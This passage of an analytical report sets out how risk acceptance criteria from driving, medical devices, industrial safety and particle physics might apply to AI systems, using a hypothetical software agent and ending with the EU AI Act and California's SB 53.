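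Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day because it has only annual averages for human mileage. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the match is looser than Quartz (2026) reported. Citing the *Los Angeles Times*, Quartz described the comparison as one with people driving identical routes over the same period.

The cars being compared may also differ in their safety equipment. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer makes a car safer by fitting automatic emergency braking, then adds an automated driver that makes it less safe. The car may still do better than the average human-driven car, because many older cars lack the braking system. Comparing it with recent cars would show that the automated driver reduces safety. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational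 Design Domain Shift* (2026) made this comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so newer equipment can explain only a small part of the difference.

Comparing crash rates requires counting the same kinds of events. Each rate also requires exposure data, meaning the miles driven, and these must be the miles on which the crashes could have occurred. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 automated-vehicle incidents per million miles, which looks close to the American figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But according to the paper, the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses, while the mileage is for California alone.

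Comparing crash rates can also mislead when the rates use different units. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%.

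*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, but this method can't show whether any type has become rarer. Waymo's figures for some kinds of injury crash illustrate the difference:

| Kind of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
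| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo had about half as many rear-end crashes as human drivers would have had. But these crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total and only about a sixth of the human total, so someone who saw only those shares might wrongly conclude that Waymo had a growing problem with them.

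Total harm can fall while harm to some people rises. Koopman and Widen quote Noah Goodall, who imagined an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. People might still reject it even though it saves a net 900 lives. In 2020, a European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face greater harm, even if total harm falls. Waymo meets this condition for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Koopman and Widen would also want results for road workers, children, people with disabilities and people with darker skin, for whom Waymo's page gives no separate rates.

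The page doesn't report deaths separately either. Koopman and Widen give an American average of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a reliable comparison.

### A comparison is one criterion among several

These results come from cars already on the road, while a safety case needs a prediction of how a new version will perform. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to release a new version. For one of these, Waymo predicts the collision rate at each level of severity from testing, simulation and past operation, and compares it with an adjusted human benchmark. It makes separate assessments of interactions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and of situations that could cause severe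 injuries. In collision-avoidance tests, Waymo's benchmark is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

The other criteria cover matters that a crash comparison could miss, such as cybersecurity and obeying traffic rules. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but where every remaining death happens because a vehicle drove through a stop sign. The risk balance would be positive, yet the public would probably not excuse the deaths.

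Waymo's safety board, which approves releases, can also cap the fleet's mileage and divide it between cities, which limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. But Waymo has not published its numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell how far below the human rate a new version's rate has to be. The people who propose, review and approve the targets all work for Waymo. Outsiders can check its crash data, because the underlying reports go to a federal regulator and Waymo publishes the files, but its release decisions are harder to check.

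The software company could make a similar comparison for hazard A. Suppose that people doing the same 10 million tasks by hand would destroy or leak data 12 times a year, and that the agent with its confirmation step does so twice a year. Suppose also that events at large firms fall from 11 a year to an average of 0.5, while those at small firms rise from one to 1.5 because small firms have nobody to check the agent's requests. The risk to small firms has then risen by half, even though the total has fallen by 83%.

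The comparison also assumes that people would have done all the tasks anyway. If customers would have done only a million of them by hand, they would have had 1.2 events a year, and the agent's two would be an increase. Waymo faces the same question about extra driving, and argues that crashes would increase only if its service raised total mileage by more than 80%, but that depends on which trips it replaces. At 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. When a taxi trip replaces a walk or a train journey, all of its mileage is extra road traffic.

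### Marginal risk and the other means available

For hazard B, the company would compare the agent with the other tools an attacker could use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Google DeepMind threshold of this kind. It concerns a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats and so increase their ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". The threshold is about marginal risk, so help the person could easily get elsewhere does not count.

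The case for measuring marginal risk is that withholding a system prevents no harm if equal systems are available. If the software company withheld its agent, attackers would use a competitor's, customers would lose a useful product and nobody would be safer. Counting all the harm attackers did with the agent would blame the company for attacks it could not have prevented. Measuring marginal risk also helps developers focus on safeguards that make a difference. Blocking a fact found in chemistry textbooks does little, while blocking step-by-step help with a failed experiment might stop an attacker.

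This argument is only as strong as the evidence that the other system is equal. For a novice attacker, a model that takes an expert a week to get running is no substitute for an agent that works immediately. The company would have to compare the two systems, with their safeguards in place, on the tasks that matter to an attacker, and consider how easily attackers could get access to each.

Even then, the baseline can rise. One developer might release a model because it adds little to what search engines offer. Another might cite that model to justify a slightly more dangerous one, and the first might then cite its competitor when it relaxes a safeguard. Some developers' policies already include clauses about rivals. Each step may be small and honestly measured, but nobody compares the latest model with the situation before the first release. This is less of a problem for GAMAB because a new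 railway usually replaces an old one and removes its risk, whereas a new AI model usually adds to the tools that attackers already have.

Many small additions can also make a large one. Suppose that attackers with today's tools have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe like hazard B. Twenty companies then each release an agent that adds 1 in 10,000:

1/1,000 + (20 × 1/10,000) = 3/1,000 a year

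Each company can truthfully say that it added only a tenth of the original risk, yet the total risk has tripled. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 1% to about 3%. If each company could instead add a tenth of whatever risk existed when it released its agent, the yearly chance would reach about 6.7 in 1,000.

Adding up the risks from all 20 agents is right only if each agent gives attackers a separate opportunity, for example because it has different weaknesses or reaches different people. If the agents are interchangeable, an attacker needs only one, and 20 may be hardly more dangerous than one. But measured by marginal risk, the first company to release is then responsible for nearly all the added risk and the other 19 for almost none. Any one company could withdraw its agent without making anyone safer, even though the added risk would disappear if all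 20 withdrew.

Marginal risk therefore measures the effect of one company's decision well, but it is a poor guide to whether the resulting risk is acceptable. A safety case can give both the risk the agent adds to that from tools available now and the total risk compared with that at a fixed date before such agents existed. The total could be handled as in MEM, which divides the allowance among 20 systems. If a regulator decided that all AI agents together could add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, an equal share for each of 20 companies would be 1 in 200,000 a year. A single company can't set the shared limit, but it can state how much of any proposed limit its agent would use.

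Habli and colleagues add that a general-purpose model leads to this kind of harm only if someone wants to do harm and has the resources to act on what the model provides. So the marginal risk of an unchanged model can rise or fall with events elsewhere. If the company accepted hazard B because a competitor's agent was just as dangerous, it would have to reassess the hazard when the competitor fixed or withdrew that agent.

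### How medical-device makers weigh benefits

A comparison with existing risks may not help the maker of a device that is dangerous but could save a patient's life. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, has a procedure for this situation. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) cites it as an example of a standard under which assessors compare the likelihood and severity of failures with criteria for tolerable risk. The manufacturer sets those criteria in advance, then reduces each risk through safer design where it can, then through protective measures such as alarms, and then through safety information and training.

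If a risk still exceeds the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis, gathering data and literature to find out whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh that risk. If they don't, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or narrows its use. Suppose a heart pump causes a stroke in 3% of patients a year, the criterion is 1%, and the manufacturer knows of no practicable way to reduce the risk. The benefits may outweigh the risk for patients who would probably die within months without the pump, but may not for patients who could take a drug instead. The manufacturer could therefore restrict the pump to the sicker group.

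The standard defines benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, patient management or public health, so the manufacturer's profits don't count.

After dealing with the risks one at a time, the manufacturer must also weigh the overall residual risk, meaning all the risk that remains, against the benefits. This guards against counting the same benefit several times. Suppose a device's benefit is valued at $20 million a year, and three hazards each cause $8 million of harm a year. The benefit outweighs each hazard alone, but not all three together, which cause $24 million of harm. An AI developer that accepts risks one at a time could make the same mistake by counting a model's benefits again for each risk.

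If the overall residual risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about the significant risks that remain. Disclosing that 3% of patients with a pump have a stroke each year helps a patient and doctor decide whether to use the pump at all, whereas an instruction to change its battery every week helps the patient avoid harm. The software company could similarly tell customers that it expects the agent to destroy or leak data about twice a year across all customers, and that small firms face a higher risk. It should not treat this notice as a safeguard, because the number of events would stay the same unless customers changed what they did.

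### Showing who gains and who bears the risk

A patient with a heart pump gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk, but many AI systems benefit some people while putting others at risk. The BIG argument, developed at York, addresses this by making the distribution of benefits and risks part of what the safety case must show.

BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument balances safety with other ethical concerns such as privacy, integrates the social and technical parts of the case, and is grounded in established safety practice. An ethics argument comes at the top, supported by safety arguments for each system. Arguments for the AI models inside those systems come below, so evidence that a model passes its tests cannot complete the case alone.

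The ethics argument follows an earlier pattern from the York group called principles-based ethics assurance. It uses four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting human autonomy. The top claim, which concerns justice, is that benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable constraints on people's autonomy are spread equitably across everyone affected. The developer must support this with separate arguments that the system brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm and does not constrain people unduly, and must then justify the trade-offs between them. Two further claims are that no group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risk without any benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

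For the software agent, the company could start by listing the groups. Suppose the agent saves customers $2 a task, or $20 million a year:

| Group | Yearly saving | Risk from hazard A | Risk from hazard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | $18 million | 0.5 events a year, down from 11 | Shared with everyone |
| Small firms | $2 million | 1.5 events a year, up from 1 | Shared with everyone |
| People whose data the firms hold | None directly | Exposure of their private data | Shared with everyone |
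| The rest of the public | None directly | None | Shared with everyone |

Customers save $20 million in total, far more than the $100,000 they lose, but the table shows two problems with the case. Small firms face more risk than before, though they also save money and might accept the trade, especially if the company gave them free backups. The people whose data the firms hold bear a risk and get no direct benefit. The original estimate left them out, since the $50,000 average loss covers only harm to the customer. The company would have to estimate these people's losses and reduce the risk to them, for example by stopping the agent from opening personal records it does not need.

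Habli and colleagues suggest using reflective equilibrium to decide what is equitable in the York argument, which includes no formula for this. In this method, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into engineering requirements. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about the same table, but the table would at least show them the distribution in dispute, which a single total would hide.

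### When benefits may count

Benefits do not normally justify a risk in HSE's unacceptable region, but under ISO 14971 they can justify a risk that exceeds the manufacturer's criteria. This difference makes sense if the patient who bears the risk also receives the benefit and can refuse the treatment. A family living beside a chemical plant may get nothing from it and have no practical way to refuse the risk, so the owner's profits are a weak reason to exceed the limit.

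Even when the people who benefit also bear the risk, reducing the risk comes before weighing it against the benefits. Otherwise, a developer could use a product's large benefits to excuse leaving out a cheap safeguard. The agent's $20 million of savings would outweigh the loss from 10 events a year, or even 100, but they don't justify leaving out a confirmation step that prevents eight of the 10.

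The developer should support its claims of benefit with evidence as good as its evidence of harm, and should count only benefits that people could not get with less risk. Future benefits need particular care because they may never arrive. Koopman and Widen discuss the argument that it is acceptable for automated vehicles to cause more deaths at first because the experience will save lives later. Present road users would then bear a risk for the sake of future ones. The same problem arises when an AI developer counts future medical discoveries against present harm. The developer should at least discount the benefit of those discoveries by the chance that they are never made.

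Counting one group's benefits against another group's harm is a fault because it treats the two groups as one person. In Goodall's example, the pedestrians who die and the occupants who live are different people. A utilitarian could answer that almost every useful policy leaves someone worse off, and that refusing to save 900 lives also has victims. That is a good objection to a rule that no group may ever lose anything. Such a rule would also be unworkable, because an analyst who compared enough small groups would find one that seemed worse off by chance alone. Twenty comparisons at the usual 95% confidence level would produce about one false alarm on average. A developer can avoid this by naming the groups before it sees the results, and by choosing them for their vulnerability or exposure.

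Before arguing that the total benefit outweighs a named group's losses, the developer can redesign the system, restrict its use or share the gains with that group. These options may be enough for hazard A, where the company can find the small firms and offer them backups. For hazard B, the company cannot identify in advance the people who might die, and it could not compensate them afterwards. To weigh its customers' savings against those people's lives, the company would need a decision from someone with the authority to act for the public, such as a regulator.

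## Criteria for catastrophic and irreversible harm

HSE's limits on individual risk do not depend on how many people die in the same accident. Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident there in a year. On average, accidents there would kill one of them every 100 years. These deaths could come from small accidents that kill one person each, or from an explosion that kills all 10,000 once in a million years. A regulator setting a limit for hazard B needs a criterion that distinguishes between these two cases.

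### Frequency against number of deaths

Engineers call this kind of risk societal risk and plot it on a graph called an FN curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Suppose a plant has a leak that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years and an explosion that kills 200 once in 100,000 years. F is then 0.00101 a year for N = 10, which includes both accidents, and 0.00001 a year for N = 100, which includes only the explosion.

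HSE sets one point on this graph as the limit of tolerable risk. For a single major industrial activity, an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the reports on the plants, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable, so the limit rests on a political decision about those plants.

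HSE warns that this limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It may therefore not be valid for hazard B, although that also starts at about 50 deaths. The limit also covers one site at a time, so if 20 companies each sold an agent that just met it, there could be a catastrophe about every 250 years.

### How the slope changes the verdict

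To judge accidents of other sizes, a regulator has to extend the point into a line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general formula:

yearly frequency of N or more deaths ≤ C ÷ N^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the line is straight and its slope is minus α. An accident with 10 times as many deaths must be 10 times rarer when α is 1, and 100 times rarer when α is 2. TU Delft calls the first line risk neutral and the second risk averse.

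HSE's document does not give a slope, so either line could pass through its point. With a slope of minus 1 the limit is 0.01 ÷ N, and with a slope of minus 2 it is 0.5 ÷ N². Suppose two plants can each have one kind of accident:

| | Plant X | Plant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an accident | 10 | 1,000 |
| Yearly frequency | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Limit with a slope of minus 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
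| Limit with a slope of minus 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 million |

If each square on graph paper represents a factor of 10, Y is two squares to the right of X and two squares below it. A line with a slope of minus 1 passes just above both points, since each plant is at half its limit. The steeper line passes one square above X and one square below Y, which puts plant X at a tenth of its limit and plant Y at 10 times its limit. Plant Y therefore fails, although both plants kill the same number of people on average.

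The Dutch line for industrial hazards has a slope of minus 2 and starts much lower, with C at 0.001. It allows an accident with 1,000 deaths only once in a billion years, so plant Y would be 5,000 times over the limit and even plant X would fail. However, the Dutch authorities use the line only as a reference and must justify the risk whether or not it crosses the line. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compared the British and Dutch systems and found that equal numbers need not mean the same thing in both. Despite the differences in law, the two countries ended up with very similar land use and levels of risk.

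TU Delft also describes a criterion that a Dutch committee on flood defences proposed for the whole country. The criterion adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths per year, which penalises rare, large accidents because their yearly toll varies most. Plant X would score about 0.68 and plant Y about 6.7.

The usual reason for this aversion is that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one disaster more than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. A disaster can also destroy the hospitals, employers and families that survivors would rely on. But a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies in a crowd, and money spent on preventing rare disasters can't also be spent on preventing common accidents. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, Dutch industrial criteria give extra weight to large death tolls, while Dutch cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death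 equally.

Lines of either slope have a logical fault, which Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, demonstrate with two systems. One kills 10 people once in 10 years, and the other kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each just meets a limit of 1 ÷ N, so together they ought to just meet the combined limit of 2 ÷ N. But accidents with 10 or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year, and the combined limit is 0.2, so the pair seems to be well within the limit. This happens because the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line, and that point differs between the two systems. A developer could exploit this by merging two hazards that barely pass. Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm from all accidents, which still allows for risk aversion by giving larger accidents extra weight.

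The choice of slope matters more as the death toll, N, rises. For lines through HSE's point, the steeper limit is stricter by a factor of N ÷ 50. The limits are equal at 50 deaths, but the steeper one is 20 times stricter at 1,000 deaths and 120 million times stricter at six billion.

### The collider and the end of the world

Physicists had to consider an event of that size in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). One fear was that collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would absorb ordinary matter until it consumed the Earth. There were strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists also argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not turn into strange matter at any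 noticeable rate.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the numbers the groups drew from this argument. Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a catastrophe over RHIC's planned 10 years was below 1 in 50 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Busza and colleagues first gave three bounds, based on different assumptions. The weakest was about 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error".

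Kent multiplied the smaller of these figures by the world's population at the time:

1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

In a world of 6 billion people, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone gives an expected 120 deaths, and a 1 in 10,000 chance gives 600,000. Kent assumes that losing many lives at once is at least as bad as losing the same number separately. If so, the 1 in 50 million chance is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120 people. Kent argues that the American government would never have approved RHIC if the experiment had been certain to kill that many, and guesses that most people would put the limit at around 10 deaths or fewer.

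The leader of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". Many people would agree, because 1 in 50 million is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which few people worry about. But unlike a swimmer, who takes that risk only for themselves, RHIC would have imposed it on everyone at once.

Dar and colleagues also wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That would be 50 million runs of 10 years, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million, so the bound would allow a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth in that time.

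Kent based an acceptable limit on British nuclear waste policy, which set a maximum risk of one in a million a year for an event that would typically kill about five people. Scaling this to six billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 (a thousand trillion) a year. Dar and colleagues' bound, spread over 10 years, was two million times higher than this limit.

Kent then counted future lives. If the population stayed at 10 billion and each person lived for 100 years, 10^17 people would live over the billion years the Earth has left. Their loss would be 10 million times worse than the loss of those now alive, so the limit would fall to 1 in 10^22 a year. Kent admits that this calculation is crude and controversial. It depends on whether killing everyone is far worse than killing almost everyone, and he thinks public opinion on that question is unknown.

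Kent's limit of 1 in 10^15 could be criticised for starting from an unusually strict waste policy. Extending HSE's point for 50 deaths with a slope of minus 1 would allow the death of six billion people about once in 600 billion years. This limit is roughly 1,700 times more lenient than Kent's, but Dar and colleagues' bound would still exceed it by a factor of about 1,200. Kent's criticism of their reassurance therefore does not depend on the waste policy.

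Both groups calculated the highest risk that the astronomical evidence would allow, and the true risk from RHIC may well have been zero. Kent tests such a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. If not, the case needs another argument. After he criticised them, Busza and colleagues withdrew their comments about safety margins, declined to say what risk was acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent does not assess those arguments in this paper, although in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* he writes that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the possible loss is global.

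Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replies that the existence of one risk does not justify adding another, avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Asteroids are also a poor baseline because people may be able to deflect them.

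Nobody had agreed on a limit before these arguments began, so the physicists who assessed the risk also judged whether it was acceptable. Kent wants society to agree on limits well before any experiment that might need them, and wants the debate to include experts who have no stake in the work.

### Losses that no probability would excuse

Some people think no probability of extinction is acceptable. HSE recognises this precautionary view in its 2001 document and says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Glashow and Wilson, two physicists who considered the collider bounds adequate, still wrote that the word "unlikely" could never be enough to calm fears of total disaster.

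Ordinary safety rules depend on learning from accidents. After a plant explodes, investigators can find the cause and regulators can tighten the limit, but nobody could do either after extinction. The risk also builds up differently. A country with a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 of a serious plant accident would have one every 5,000 years on average and would recover from each. The same yearly risk of extinction would give humanity about an 18% chance of ending within 1,000 years.

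Nobody can prove that the probability of a disaster is zero, so a literal ban on such risks would rule out many activities and could rule out technologies that protect people from other disasters. Kent thinks the complaint that very strict limits are "impossibly Utopian" is premature. He argues that RHIC's physicists could probably have lowered their bounds on the risk a great deal through more theoretical work and perhaps some cautious early experiments.

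A more workable precautionary rule would accept an activity only if there is a good reason to believe the disaster can't happen, not just a low estimated probability. For example, physicists at Los Alamos had worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight. Konopinski and colleagues concluded from established physics that such a reaction could not reasonably be expected to spread, and they gave no probability. Yet Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent can't see how anyone could have calculated such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested Compton had made the figure up and said it was far too large.

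This rule is much harder to satisfy for an AI system. No law of physics stops attackers from misusing a software agent, so a company that accepted the rule would have to show that the agent lacked the necessary abilities or keep it out of use. The rule also needs a threshold, because almost nobody would apply it to an accident that killed 50 people. Its supporters have to choose a death toll, somewhere between 50 and extinction, above which no probability is acceptable, and any exact figure will look arbitrary.

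### The cost of holding back

Refusing a risk can also lead to deaths. Suppose an AI system would lead to medicines that save a million people a year. Delaying its release by a year would then result in a million deaths, the same as the expected toll from a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. Anyone who cares only about expected deaths among present people should therefore prefer release if a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by less than 1 in 8,000. If Kent's 10^17 future lives are included, that threshold falls to 1 in 100 billion. People who agree on every fact about the system could thus disagree by a factor of more than 10 million about how much risk reduction would justify the delay, because they value future generations differently.

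The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar trade-off between economic growth and existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. The calculation depends on how much people value extra income once they are already well off. In an invented example, suppose that life at today's income is worth 10 units and extinction is worth zero. AI would double everyone's income five times, and each doubling would add one unit, making life worth 15. People would then break even at a one-in-three chance of extinction:

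(1 − 1/3) × 15 = 10

If each doubling added only half as much as the one before, life would be worth about 11.9 units, and the break-even risk would be about 16%. Both break-even risks are far higher than Kent's limit, because the calculation counts only people now alive and treats the benefits as enormous.

The main weakness of such a calculation is that it includes only two options, taking the risk now or giving up the benefits forever. A developer can often wait, improve the safeguards and release the system later, which loses only the benefits during the delay. That loss may be large, but it is far smaller than losing all the benefits. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, although many people would refuse a one-in-six chance of death for any income.

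Kent accepts that benefits matter, and that RHIC might have led to a discovery that saved many lives. But he points out that the public had been told the risk was negligible, which benefits could never show. They could at most justify the risk. A developer that argues from benefits should therefore state both the risk and the benefit openly and let someone else weigh them.

### Limits proposed for frontier AI

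AI developers have mostly avoided stating an acceptable probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies did not appear to use risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies instead used capability thresholds, which specify the abilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help someone acquire a biological weapon. Abilities are easier to test than risks, but a company that sets capability thresholds without considering likelihood may tolerate far more risk from one ability than from another.

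Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. For hazard B, suppose a regulator has decided that the agent may add at most 1 in 200,000 a year to the risk of catastrophe. The company expects 10 groups of attackers a year to seek the agent's help, and expects its safeguards to stop 99% of them. The help must then raise a group's chance of success by no more than:

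1/200,000 ÷ (10 × 1%) = 1/20,000

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the agent's help would exceed that figure. If better safeguards stopped 99.9% of the groups, the company could allow an increase of 1 in 2,000. The company would then base its everyday decisions on tests of the agent's abilities. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine the capability threshold or the decision to release a model, so they want risk thresholds to inform these choices alongside other considerations. They also warn that a strict threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each step towards the harm, so that none of them controls the final figure.

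They don't propose a number, but they set out what it would have to cover. A threshold for one kind of attack should be stricter than a threshold for all attacks together, because it covers only part of the total risk. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum of the three. The threshold also needs a time period, and one year could be too short to include a weapon that takes several years to build. Koessler and colleagues would add a margin of safety that grows with the size and irreversibility of the harm.

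Other industries do not offer an agreed figure to copy. For an event with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A sample objective for AI from Buhl and colleagues, also published in 2024, falls within that range:

| Limit for an event with 1,000 or more deaths | Highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|
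| HSE's point, extended with a slope of minus 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| HSE's point, extended with a slope of minus 2 | 1 in 2 million |
| Buhl and colleagues' sample objective for an AI system | 1 in 10 million |
| Dutch line for industrial hazards | 1 in 1 billion |

The AI objective is stricter than either extension of the British limit and 100 times more lenient than the Dutch one. The comparison is rough because each industrial limit applies to one plant, while people across the world may use the same AI system.

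More recent figures for AI, such as those in the RAISE Act and in Barrett and colleagues' 2026 review, define how severe an event must be but not how often it may happen, so someone still has to add a probability. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to do this because the public bears the risk, but they want companies to start experimenting with thresholds before regulators act.

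### Does ALARP solve the problem of infinite severity?

Feakins and colleagues raise a problem with any calculation of this kind. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so every such model would be equally unacceptable. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a risk owner may deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

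But with an infinite loss, ALARP fails in the same way. A safeguard that lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion would have an infinite benefit, so no finite sacrifice could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every conceivable safeguard, including never releasing the model. Counting the benefits of release wouldn't resolve this, since a model that might save humanity from another disaster would also have an infinite benefit.

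The calculation works only if the loss is finite. Kent's figures of six billion present lives and 10^17 future lives are enormous, but they can be multiplied and compared. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death prevented, a safeguard that removed a one-in-a-billion chance of killing six billion people would be worth £6 million. ALARP can therefore be applied to a finite catastrophe, but as with hazard B, the result is no more reliable than the estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

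British practice gives only limited help in setting criteria for large disasters. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, written for sites with major accident hazards, quotes guidance that judgements of gross disproportion should take account of whether many people could die at once. Yet HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* records a policy of not forcing companies to reduce risks that are a concern only because many people could die at once. HSE instead asks companies to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and expects larger improvements when old plants are replaced.

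ALARP helps a developer decide which further safeguards to adopt. If a cheap safeguard clearly reduces the chance of catastrophe, the developer should adopt it, even without knowing the exact probability or the value of future generations. But ALARP cannot establish whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept. A developer can cite cost as a reason not to reduce a risk further only if the risk is already below the limit of what is tolerable. Nobody with public authority has set that limit for an extinction risk, so a developer that appeals to ALARP alone has not shown that the risk is tolerable.

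## The criteria AI developers and laws apply

Several laws and company policies in force or agreed by late 2026 address the residual risk of advanced AI systems. Most require developers to reduce that risk to an acceptable level or put sufficient safeguards in place, but the main ones do not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. They differ in who judges the risk and how much of that judgement outsiders can check.

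### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rule on residual risk. Article 9(5) covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, although the duties for these systems do not yet apply. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must take measures until the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". ISO 14971 sets the same two requirements for makers of medical devices. Article 9(5) sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not specify who judges it, so the provider makes the first judgement.

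The same Article requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost. The provider must also add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, but only "where appropriate", so it can still argue that a control costs too much.

The hypothetical software agent would probably fall outside Article 9(5), because editing files and sending messages are not high-risk uses in themselves. If the company sold the agent for screening job applicants, the Article would cover it.

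The AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter commits them to four steps:

- They define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached.
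- They explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
- They add a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk and the safeguards.
- They go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable.

Suppose the software company's tier for hazard B starts when the agent completes 50% of a set of attack-planning tests. With a safety margin of 10 percentage points, the company would treat an agent that scored 45% as having reached the tier. The Code requires a margin but lets the developer choose its size, so a margin of one point could look compliant until the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, questioned it.

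California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines the harm more exactly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

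Hazard B is wider than California's definition. If human attackers closely directed the agent through a cyberattack that cost $1 billion, the incident might not count under that definition, because people were overseeing the agent.

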